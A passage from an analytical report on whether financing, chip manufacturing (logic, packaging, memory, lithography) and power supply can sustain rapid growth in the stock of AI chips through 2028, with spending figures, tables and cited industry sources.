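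The gap between what the companies spend and what they generate will grow quickly if spending does. The five companies are on pace to generate about $740 billion in 2026. If that amount keeps rising 29% a year, it will reach about $960 billion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028. If spending grows 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year, the four largest companies alone would spend $300 billion to $400 billion more than all five generate in 2027, and $0.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion more in 2028. If spending grew only 1.4-fold a year, the gap in 2028 would be about $200 billion.

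### Where the rest of the money comes from

The companies began by keeping cash they used to give to shareholders. They cut purchases of their own shares from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026. Ending share purchases and dividends altogether would free only about $50 billion more over nine months.

The five companies then turned to investors, and by early June they had raised $255 billion in 2026 by selling bonds and new shares. That was more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The Decoder reported that Alphabet raised $85 billion from a share sale. Amazon borrowed another $48 billion in the third quarter.

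Goldman Sachs expects the large technology companies to borrow another $400 billion in 2027. That would roughly cover the 2027 gap if spending grew by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. Covering the 2028 gap would take 2 to 3.5 times as much new money.

Credit ratings could limit borrowing. Many bond funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt, so a company that loses this rating has fewer potential lenders and pays more interest. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's had warned that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at the big spenders. Moody's put the direct debt of the five companies and CoreWeave at about $460 billion. This is modest compared with yearly operating cash flow of $740 billion, and most of the companies could borrow much more.

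Oracle cannot increase its own spending fast enough. S&P Global cut its rating to one notch above junk in the summer of 2026, and Oracle has since promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional AI financing through its 2030 fiscal year. It also expects capital spending to peak in this fiscal year and the next. Oracle can keep building because its customers now pay for some of its equipment, including $11.4 billion of the $28.5 billion it spent in the latest quarter, but those customers must then raise the money themselves.

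Leases also shift the borrowing to the owner of the data center or chips, who has to raise most of the cost at the start, while the company renting them pays over many years. CoreWeave and Nebius, which both rent out AI chips, plan to invest about $38 billion and $27 billion respectively in 2026, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). They have far less cash flow than the hyperscalers. If their lenders became worried, leasing would slow down first, even if the hyperscalers still wanted the capacity.

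Private credit (loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or public bond markets) pays for some of the largest deals. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loan, and the chips serve as collateral.

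Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees most of the loan. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would cover up to about $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. Google similarly supports another $15.2 billion of data center loans.

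Epoch AI concludes from these deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. The deals are strong evidence for 2026 and 2027 but weaker evidence for 2028, because such guarantees may not scale. Broadcom and its partners want to finance over 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. On the same terms, Broadcom would have to guarantee $500 billion or more, while its AI chip business was earning less than $17 billion a quarter in mid-2026.

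The guarantees also make suppliers more vulnerable to a slump. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose chip sales while having to cover its customers' debts. Amazon faces a related risk because it owns a stake in Anthropic, which is also a major customer. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-cash income, mainly from a rise in the value of this stake, which it could not spend on chips.

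An article in The Information argues that capital has become the main bottleneck, the opposite of Epoch AI's conclusion. The article accompanied a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which all rent out AI chips and rely on outside money. Both views can be right, because a gigawatt of capacity is much easier to finance when Google guarantees it than when only a young cloud company does.

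### Revenue and contracted demand

Outside investors can cover the gap for a few years, but AI products eventually have to earn the money back. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses had about $110 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 1.6 times as much as a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue doubled, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Amazon's AWS grew 39%. All three were growing faster than before, and Amazon expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

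AI developers' revenue has grown even faster. Anthropic's annualized revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Adding these figures to cloud revenue would count some money twice, because the developers spend much of their income renting chips from the cloud companies.

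The revenue cloud companies need depends partly on how long their equipment lasts. If everything Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft buy in 2026 for about $590 billion lasts five years, it would add $118 billion a year to their costs, before electricity or interest. That is over a quarter of their current yearly cloud revenue. The cost that cloud revenue must cover is probably smaller, because some of the equipment supports their other businesses and buildings last longer than chips. Revenue growing at its present rate of 1.6-fold a year could cover the cost of the equipment bought in 2026. But if spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year, costs would eventually grow faster than revenue.

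The companies also have signed contracts for future sales, which were worth $677 billion at Microsoft, $664 billion at Oracle and $578 billion at AWS, or about $1.9 trillion in all. These contracts help the companies borrow, because lenders can see who will pay. Oracle expects to turn about half of its total into revenue within three years.

But these contracts are reliable only if the customers are, and a few AI developers account for much of the demand. Microsoft's ties to OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026). Microsoft's contract backlog also stopped growing that quarter, and new bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). One quarter is weak evidence, especially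 because a very large earlier order from OpenAI makes comparisons uneven.

S&P Global expects the five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029. If that is right, they will need outside money throughout the forecast period.

### The autumn sell-off

Investors became much less patient in October 2026. Meta's shares fell sharply after results that looked strong at first, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. A week later, Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, but its shares lost 12.6% in a day, their largest fall since the company went public. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost more than $2 trillion in value over the month, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Investors doubted that AI spending would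 pay off soon enough and worried about the cost of borrowing.

24/7 Wall St., in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), reported that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

Chip orders need not fall when share prices do. A lower share price doesn't reduce the cash a company already has. It makes selling new shares less attractive, since the company has to give up more ownership to raise the same amount, but most of the funds for 2026 came from operations and bonds. Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, nearly forty times its deficit for the quarter.

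Much of the coming spending is also hard to cancel. By late October, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at the five companies, including leases of up to 30 years. The lenders to Anthropic's TPU project agreed to pay out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027, in stages as the chips arrive. A company that has paid for a building and its power connection loses money if it leaves the building empty.

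In a smaller slump in July, for example, chip shares fell on fears that spending would slow. Amazon then raised its plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its own by about $15 billion. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reported that the shares of several suppliers rebounded. The four companies' October plans were also almost unchanged, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because of late deliveries. Even so, the plans leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter of 2026, about the same as in the third, so spending may level off after rising 22% in one quarter.

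In a long slump in share prices, companies that depend on investors, such as CoreWeave and the AI developers, would run short of money first and rent less capacity. Data center companies indicated in July that they could slow spending if necessary. The larger companies would probably finish the sites they had started but plan fewer new ones, which would cut chip purchases a year or more later. If share prices stay low through the spring of 2027, the effect on additions to the chip stock might not appear until 2028, when a nine-month doubling requires by far the most money.

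## Whether factories can make enough logic, packaging and memory

Every AI chip needs logic dies, which do the computing, from the most advanced factories, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging step that joins the two. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has limited it since. By 2028 the main limit will probably be logic. Manufacturers' expansion plans look sufficient for a stock of 200 million H100e by the end of that year, but probably not for additions that keep doubling every nine months until then.

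### From wafer to finished chip

Nvidia's B300 is a typical example. TSMC builds the chip's computing circuits layer by layer on a logic wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across, using a process from its 5-nanometer family. (Names like "5-nanometer" and "3-nanometer" identify generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuits into the same area.) TSMC then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and each B300 needs two large ones. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 50% to 85% of the dies usually work at this level of technology, and a 5-nanometer wafer costs about $17,500.

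SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the memory dies and stacks them. A B300 has eight stacks holding 288 gigabytes in total, compared with 80 gigabytes in an H100.

TSMC then sets the computing dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than ordinary packaging allows. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. A failed package is expensive because the dies and memory already attached to it are lost. Testing takes longer with each generation. Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* that Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as Hopper chips, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

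Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and starts packaging about eight weeks before the sale. Most chips sold in the last quarter of 2028 will therefore contain parts made in the third quarter or earlier.

The scarcest input sets the number of chips:

chips = the smallest of (logic wafers / logic wafers per chip), (packaging wafers / packaging wafers per chip) and (memory / memory per chip)

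If TSMC could make dies for 10 million chips and package 9 million, but memory makers could supply only enough for 8 million, buyers would get 8 million chips, and making more dies would not increase that number.

In practice the limit is somewhat flexible. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including memory it had bought in advance, so it could get through a short supply interruption. Designers can also change their designs, for example by putting less memory on each chip.

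### Which input ran short

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. A second Epoch AI estimate, with different assumptions about production times, gives 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

The quarterly figures show the shortage moving from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the designers' share fell to about 85% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The figures for single quarters are uncertain because Epoch AI has to guess when companies used the parts in their inventories. The remaining supply was not all spare, because Epoch AI does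 not track designers such as Huawei, Meta and Microsoft.

Chinese companies used to buy much of the remaining HBM. In December 2024, just before new US export controls took effect, Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). After that, nearly all the supply went to American designers.

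The four designers' spending on HBM rose 2.6 times, from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, while the whole HBM market grew only 1.9 times. The rest of the increase came from taking a larger share of the market, which made the growth in memory look easier than it was. That share reached 97%, so it can hardly rise further.

### How fast each input has to grow

Additions to the chip stock can grow because factories process more silicon or because each piece of silicon does more computing:

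growth in additions = growth in the input × growth in H100e per unit of input

Epoch AI's estimates of the four designers' component spending show how this worked in 2025, when additions grew 2.7 times. The last two columns assume that H100e per unit of each input keeps improving at the 2025 rate. In the second-to-last column, additions double every nine months, while in the last they grow at the slower rate that would bring the sold stock to 200 million H100e.

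| Input | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Growth | Yearly growth needed for additions to grow 2.5× | Yearly growth needed to reach 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| Packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1× | 1.9× | 1.5× |
| Memory | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6× | 2.4× | 1.8× |

Spending is a good proxy for quantity for logic, because Epoch AI uses one price per wafer for each process. It is a rougher proxy for packaging, because Blackwell needs a more expensive type, and for memory, because the price per gigabyte differs between generations.

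In 2025 most of the growth came from more silicon. Each logic wafer yielded only about 1.2 times as many H100e as the year before, and each dollar of memory supported hardly any more. These gains were small partly because Nvidia had made chips it had not sold.

Rubin should deliver much more computing per unit of silicon. Patel estimates that a Blackwell chip performs 1,000 to 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a Rubin chip about 5,000, at least 2.5 times as many, and both have two large computing dies. If 8-bit speed rises equally and the whole market improves by a similar amount between mid-2026 and the end of 2028, H100e per unit of silicon will grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Logic and packaging would then need to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year for additions to double every nine months, or 1.4 a year to reach 200 million H100e. AI 2027 assumed that chip production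 would grow by a factor of 1.65 a year.

### Packaging

TSMC has nearly doubled its packaging capacity in each of the last two years, but does not publish the figures, so the numbers come from analysts and suppliers:

| Date | TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | about 130,000 |
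| End of 2027 | 200,000–260,000 |

The figure for 2026 is higher than TSMC's first target, which 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reported as 110,000 wafers a month. According to the same report, TSMC is aiming for about 200,000 in 2027, which suppliers regard as a minimum, and optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000. Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000.

Other reports describe slower growth. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) has capacity reaching 260,000 only in 2028.

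A forecast by the research firm DIGITIMES suggests that packaging could support a nine-month doubling through 2027. DIGITIMES expects customers to need 2.165 million of TSMC's packaging wafers in 2027, an average of 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. That is about 1.8 times the average capacity in 2026, if capacity rises steadily during that year.

DIGITIMES also expects companies to ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027. For additions to grow 2.5-fold a year from mid-2026, buyers would have to add about 71 million H100e in 2027, an average of 2.7 per chip. A B300 counts as 2.5 H100e and a TPU v7 as 2.3, so a moderate number of Rubins would raise the average to 2.7. The forecast covers shipments of chips that DIGITIMES considers high-end, so it may not match Epoch AI's count exactly.

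Other companies are taking over some of TSMC's packaging work. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor, which package chips for other firms, to use 466,000 wafers for similar packages in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Much of this is for server processors that would otherwise compete with AI chips for TSMC's lines. Intel's alternative, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Amazon plans to use it for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google for its TPU v9 a year later. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reported that Intel's newest version could provide capacity equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028.

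Under the reported plans, capacity would grow more slowly in 2028. If TSMC ends that year at 260,000 wafers a month, its average capacity will be only about 1.4 times that of 2027, or 1.5 times with Intel's share included. With better chips, additions to the stock could be about twice those of 2027. If additions had grown at the nine-month rate until then, the stock of chips sold would still reach roughly 260 million H100e.

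TSMC also has time to raise these plans, because packaging equipment takes less than a year to arrive. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, put the wait at seven to nine months or more. In July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them. By October, according to Tom's Hardware, TSMC had placed the year's equipment orders at existing prices, apparently because it valued fast delivery over discounts. It has also ordered $2 billion of interposers from GlobalFoundries over five years, with production increasing from the first half of 2028.

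Packaging is still scarce. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the company's CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). But TSMC nearly doubles its packaging capacity every year and can order more machines a year ahead, so packaging is unlikely to be the main obstacle in 2028.

### Memory

Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market grew only 1.5 times in a year, from about $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If that rate continues and each H100e uses the same amount of memory, additions could also grow only 1.5 times a year, which is too slow to reach even 200 million H100e.

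The three memory makers are trying to increase supply faster. Epoch AI reports that all three have effectively sold out and that the shortage should last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the lithography machines in them. In March 2026, Patel said that Nvidia already had about $90 billion of long-term supply contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory companies.

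Memory makers cannot produce much more in response to these offers before 2028, because they lack factories to put the equipment in. They lost money in 2023 and stopped building. When prices recovered, they waited several months before starting new factories, and Patel expects no significant output from those until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a factory in Taiwan that made older kinds of chips, while SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to increase output at their existing sites.

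This slows additions more if designers put more memory on each chip. A B200 has 192 gigabytes and a B300 has 288, yet both count as 2.5 H100e, so replacing B200s with B300s raises the memory needed per H100e from 77 to 115 gigabytes. Nvidia's customers were making this switch in late 2025 and early 2026, when HBM was the scarcest input. The switch probably contributed to the slow growth in additions in the first half of 2026.

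Rubin could reverse this. If it has about as much memory as a B300 but does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, it needs only 46 gigabytes per H100e, so the same supply of HBM would support 2.5 times as many H100e. With that gain spread over the two and a half years to the end of 2028, memory supply would need to grow by a factor of only about 1.7 a year to sustain a nine-month doubling, and 1.3 a year to reach 200 million.

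H100e doesn't account for memory, which matters most when chips run AI agents. A memory shortage might therefore reduce the number of H100e less than it reduces the useful work those chips can do.

Designers can't easily replace HBM with ordinary memory because a chip has limited space along its edges for memory connections. Patel calculates that one stack of Rubin's HBM transfers about 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary memory using the same length of edge transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, or 20 to 40 times less.

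### Taking memory from phones and computers

Ordinary memory and HBM start from the same kind of wafer, so a memory maker with no spare factory space can make more HBM by making less memory for phones and computers. According to Patel, HBM holds a third to a quarter as many bits as ordinary memory for the same wafer area, so each extra gigabyte of HBM means three or four fewer gigabytes for phones and computers.

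The price of ordinary memory had about tripled by March 2026, to roughly $12 a gigabyte. Patel estimated that this added about $100 to the cost of a 12-gigabyte iPhone, and that storage added more. The increase affects cheap phones more because memory makes up a larger share of their cost and their makers earn less on each one. Smartphone sales had already fallen from 1.4 billion a year to about 1.1 billion. SemiAnalysis projected about 800 million for 2026 and 500 to 600 million for 2027.

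This frees less memory than you would expect from those numbers, because most of the lost sales are of cheaper phones with little memory. But phones, computers and other consumer devices still used more than half of all memory in early 2026, so manufacturers could still shift a lot of it to AI.

Diverting memory wafers from consumer devices to HBM would not sustain AI's current growth for long. If HBM takes 20% of memory wafers and consumer devices take 50%, doubling HBM output without new factories would require another 20% of all wafers, or 40% of the consumer share. A second doubling would require another 40% of all wafers, but consumer devices would have only 30% left. Diverting wafers could therefore cover one doubling, which might be enough to last until the new factories open.

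AI buyers will also have to pay more for HBM. At $12 a gigabyte, ordinary memory sells for about as much as an older generation of HBM did in late 2024. A wafer of ordinary memory holds three or four times as many gigabytes as a wafer of HBM, so at those prices memory makers would earn far more from it. To keep their supply, AI buyers might have to pay around $40 a gigabyte for HBM. For a B300, an increase of $30 a gigabyte would add about $8,600 to a price of $43,000. That is a large increase, but it wouldn't stop most buyers while demand exceeds supply.

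Samsung forecast that its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). Profits that large give memory makers a reason to build factories and the money to build them, but the factories still take about two years.

### Advanced logic

In 2025, AI companies could have bought many more logic wafers, because logic factories also make chips for phones, computers and networks, and AI companies can outbid those customers. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging already go almost entirely to AI, so making more AI chips requires new production lines for both. Epoch AI therefore considered logic less of a constraint than memory or packaging, but expects logic supply to tighten as AI chips move to 3-nanometer production. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350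 have already moved, and Nvidia will follow with Rubin.

TSMC's accounts allow a rough estimate of how many 3-nanometer wafers it makes. These wafers made up 33% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as 张雅琦 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*. If wafers of all kinds brought in 85% of total revenue, as they did in late 2025, 3-nanometer wafers brought in about $13 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. At Epoch AI's figure of $20,000 per wafer, that is about 650,000 wafers in the quarter, or 2.6 million a year. The number is lower if prices have risen.

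AI chips will need a large part of TSMC's present 3-nanometer output by 2028. The four designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, when buyers added 13.3 million H100e, so each wafer yielded roughly 33 H100e. Suppose that average doubles to about 70 by 2028, as Rubin and its successors replace older chips. If additions grow 2.5 times a year from mid-2026, buyers would add about 177 million H100e in 2028. That would take 2.5 million wafers, nearly all of TSMC's present 3-nanometer output. To reach a stock of 200 million H100e, buyers would need to add about 100 million that year, which would take 1.4 million wafers.

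Patel's figures are less favorable because he includes the processors, switches and network chips that surround AI chips in a data center. He estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers. A gigawatt of Blackwell supplies about 1.2 million H100e, and a gigawatt of Rubin would supply 3 million if Rubin did 2.5 times as much work on the same power. Rubin will probably use more power, so 2 million is a reasonable guess. At 2 million H100e per gigawatt, a nine-month doubling would require 4.9 million 3-nanometer wafers in 2028, and reaching 200 million H100e would require about 2.8 million wafers.

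TSMC is expanding, but most of its new factories start late in the forecast period. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that a new 3-nanometer factory in Tainan is due to start in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. TSMC is installing equipment in its second Arizona factory and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. A 3-nanometer factory in Japan should follow in 2028. A factory that opens in mid-2028 will add little to that year's chip sales, because output rises gradually and each wafer needs another ten weeks to become a finished product.

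In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was also converting existing 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capital projects in 2026, 70% to 80% of it on advanced processes. Its chief financial officer said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion, although by October he acknowledged that equipment was in short supply. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect capital spending to rise again in 2027, to an average of $75 billion.

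If all this raised 3-nanometer output by half, to nearly 4 million wafers in 2028, AI could reach 200 million H100e by using about 70% of those wafers, even by Patel's count. By the same count, a nine-month doubling would still require moving many AI chips to the newer 2-nanometer process. TSMC expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027, but phone makers also want that capacity.

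New competitors will probably arrive too late to change this. Elon Musk aims to reach volume production at his planned Terafab factory in the second half of 2028, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), but he called the schedule highly uncertain.

### Can AI companies outbid everyone else?

AI companies can afford higher prices. In the last quarter of 2025, the four designers spent $17.4 billion on components, while buyers spent $60.1 billion on AI chips. Even if every component doubled in price and designers passed on the whole increase, AI chips would cost only about 30% more.

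Epoch AI estimates that logic stayed at 13% to 14% of AI chip component costs from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%. TSMC is reportedly considering extra charges for customers who want more than their allocation, which could raise some costs by up to 25%. A 25% increase in the price of logic would add about 1% to the price of an AI chip. A maker of cheap phones would find such an increase much harder to absorb.

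But TSMC considers more than price when it allocates wafers. Patel says it prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors because it expects their demand to be steadier. By his reconstruction, Google asked for many more TPUs in late 2025, and TSMC offered perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Customers who committed early did better, and Patel expects Nvidia to get most of the 3-nanometer supply.

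AI chip makers can get some capacity without outbidding other customers, because Apple, which until recently used most of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, is moving to 2-nanometer production. But smartphone chips brought in only 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while the category that includes AI chips brought in 68%. Taking half of the phone makers' capacity would free about a tenth of TSMC's production by revenue. That would help for about a year, after which AI chip output could grow only as fast as factory capacity.

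### Lithography machines

Patel argues that after 2028 even new factories will not be enough, because they will lack extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Making advanced chips requires these machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs $300 million to $400 million.

His calculation starts from the 55,000 3-nanometer wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips raise this to about 2 million. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do about 590,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.

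Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines when Patel spoke in March 2026. He expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if chipmakers used the machines for nothing else.

The same arithmetic gives roughly 500 lithography machines by the end of 2028. At 2 million H100e per gigawatt, a nine-month doubling would take 89 gigawatts of chips that year and occupy about 310 machines, or 60% of the total. Reaching 200 million H100e would take about 50 gigawatts and 175 machines, or 35%. Lithography therefore doesn't rule out either outcome by 2028, but a 60% share would leave far fewer machines for all other advanced chips and memory. If the nine-month doubling continued through 2029, additions would grow another 2.5 times and need more machines than exist, unless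 the chips improved greatly.

The argument that money can speed up expansion is weaker for ASML than for TSMC. The ASML machines needed to make chips for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs around $50 billion, so AI companies could easily pay ASML several times its current price. But ASML depends on thousands of specialized suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, and these suppliers cannot train workers and expand quickly. ASML has also fallen short of its expansion plans before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML wanted enough capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, above the 70 in Patel's estimate for 2026. Weak demand from memory makers may partly explain the shortfall, in which case a strong market could bring faster growth.

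The calculation also leaves out improvements in the machines. ASML is working to double the power of the light source, which would let each machine process more wafers. Chipmakers could also make some AI chips with older 7-nanometer processes, though Patel doubts they would do this on a large scale because the chips would be slower and use more power. Either change would raise his limit, but both are more likely to matter in 2030 than in 2028.

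### Taiwan and export controls

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers, mostly in Taiwan. All of its advanced packaging is in Taiwan, according to TecnoAndroid, so it has to fly wafers there from Arizona to package them. It is building nearly 20 factories, 13 of them in Taiwan.

An earthquake, a blockade or a war could therefore stop most of the world's AI chip production within weeks. The effect on the 2028 forecast would depend heavily on when production stopped. In the central forecast of 270 million H100e, buyers add about 42 million in the third quarter of 2028 and 52 million in the fourth. Losing the fourth quarter's additions would leave about 220 million, and losing both quarters' additions would leave about 175 million.

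China could also restrict materials that chipmakers need. In October, TSMC began early talks with equipment suppliers about machines that use fewer rare-earth parts, in case Chinese export restrictions interrupt supplies.

US export controls have so far shifted chips and memory between countries more than they have reduced production, but they can leave finished chips unsold for a while. After new rules in April 2025, Nvidia had to write off about 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, equal to only about 100,000 H100e because the H20 is so weak. At the end of 2025, Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock, which it probably intended to sell in China once it got permission. These were equal to 700,000 H100e, or 3.5% of all the capacity sold by then.

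## Whether there will be enough power and data centers

Shortages of power and data centers probably won't stop companies from buying 200 million H100e by the end of 2028, but they could leave many of the chips idle. The chips bought in 2028 would need almost twice as much new power as those bought in 2026. If additions kept doubling every nine months, the 2028 chips would need about three times as much.

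### Converting chips to power

Epoch AI estimates the power AI chips need by multiplying each chip's rated power by the number sold, then multiplying the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses. The 2.5 comes from a data center full of Nvidia's GB200 racks, and it fits the finding in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that GPUs account for about 40% of the power in an AI data center. By this method, all the chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of facility power at full load, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. Those chips add up to 20 million H100e, so each H100e would need about 1.5 kilowatts.

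OpenAI's fleet seems to need less power per H100e than the world's stock. At the end of 2025 it had about 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Most of the difference is probably because OpenAI's gigawatts cover only computing equipment. For an H100 with a rated draw of 700 watts, Epoch AI's multiplier gives 1,750 watts for the whole facility, compared with 1,450 for the equipment alone. For Blackwell chips the figures are about 1,190 and 840 watts per H100e. Including cooling and losses therefore raises OpenAI's figure by 20% to 40%, to between 1.3 and 1.5 kilowatts. The world's stock also includes more weak old chips such as the A100, which needs about 3.2 kilowatts of facility power per H100e.

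Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's H100e from its gigawatts, so the 1.1 kilowatts is not an independent measurement. The Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, is a better check. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* puts its peak draw at 1.2 gigawatts, and Epoch AI expected it to reach about 1 million H100e in November 2026. That is about 1.2 kilowatts per H100e, which matches the multiplier's figure for Blackwell.

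Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the energy efficiency of leading machines improved about 1.34 times a year, and Epoch AI's more recent figure for AI hardware is about 1.4. If the stock doubles every nine months, its power needs grow more slowly:

growth in power = growth in compute / growth in efficiency = 2.52 / 1.34 = 1.88 times a year

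Power then doubles every 13 months, or every 14 if efficiency improves 1.4 times a year.

### How much power the forecast needs

The power needed in 2028 depends mostly on how quickly Rubin and its successors replace Blackwell. In January 2026, PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reported Epoch AI's estimate that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would eventually have about 5 million H100e and use 3 to 3.3 gigawatts. That is a little over 0.6 kilowatts per H100e. A stock split equally between chips like those and Blackwells would average 0.9 kilowatts per H100e.

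This table gives the facility power for the newspaper's 200 million H100e and for the 320 million that a nine-month doubling from mid-2026 would produce:

| Average facility power per H100e | 200 million H100e | 320 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 kilowatts | 120 GW | 190 GW |
| 0.9 kilowatts | 180 GW | 290 GW |
| 1.2 kilowatts | 240 GW | 380 GW |

The low case, an average of 0.6 kilowatts per H100e, is optimistic. The 32 million H100e sold by mid-2026 already need about 44 gigawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts each, so chips sold later would have to average only about 0.45 to 0.5 kilowatts per H100e.

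Chips also don't need power until someone installs them. If installation happens three months after sale, about 166 million of 200 million H100e sold would be in operation, and they would need 150 gigawatts in the middle case.

For builders, the yearly increase matters more than the total. If chips sold in 2026 need 1.2 kilowatts per H100e, those sold in 2027 need 0.9 and those sold in 2028 need 0.6, each year's purchases require this much new facility power:

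| Path | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold stock reaches 200 million H100e | 33 GW | 45 GW | 60 GW |
| Additions double every nine months | 34 GW | 64 GW | 106 GW |

In the second case, the chips bought in 2028 alone would need almost as much power capacity as all the world's data centers have today.

### The International Energy Agency's projection

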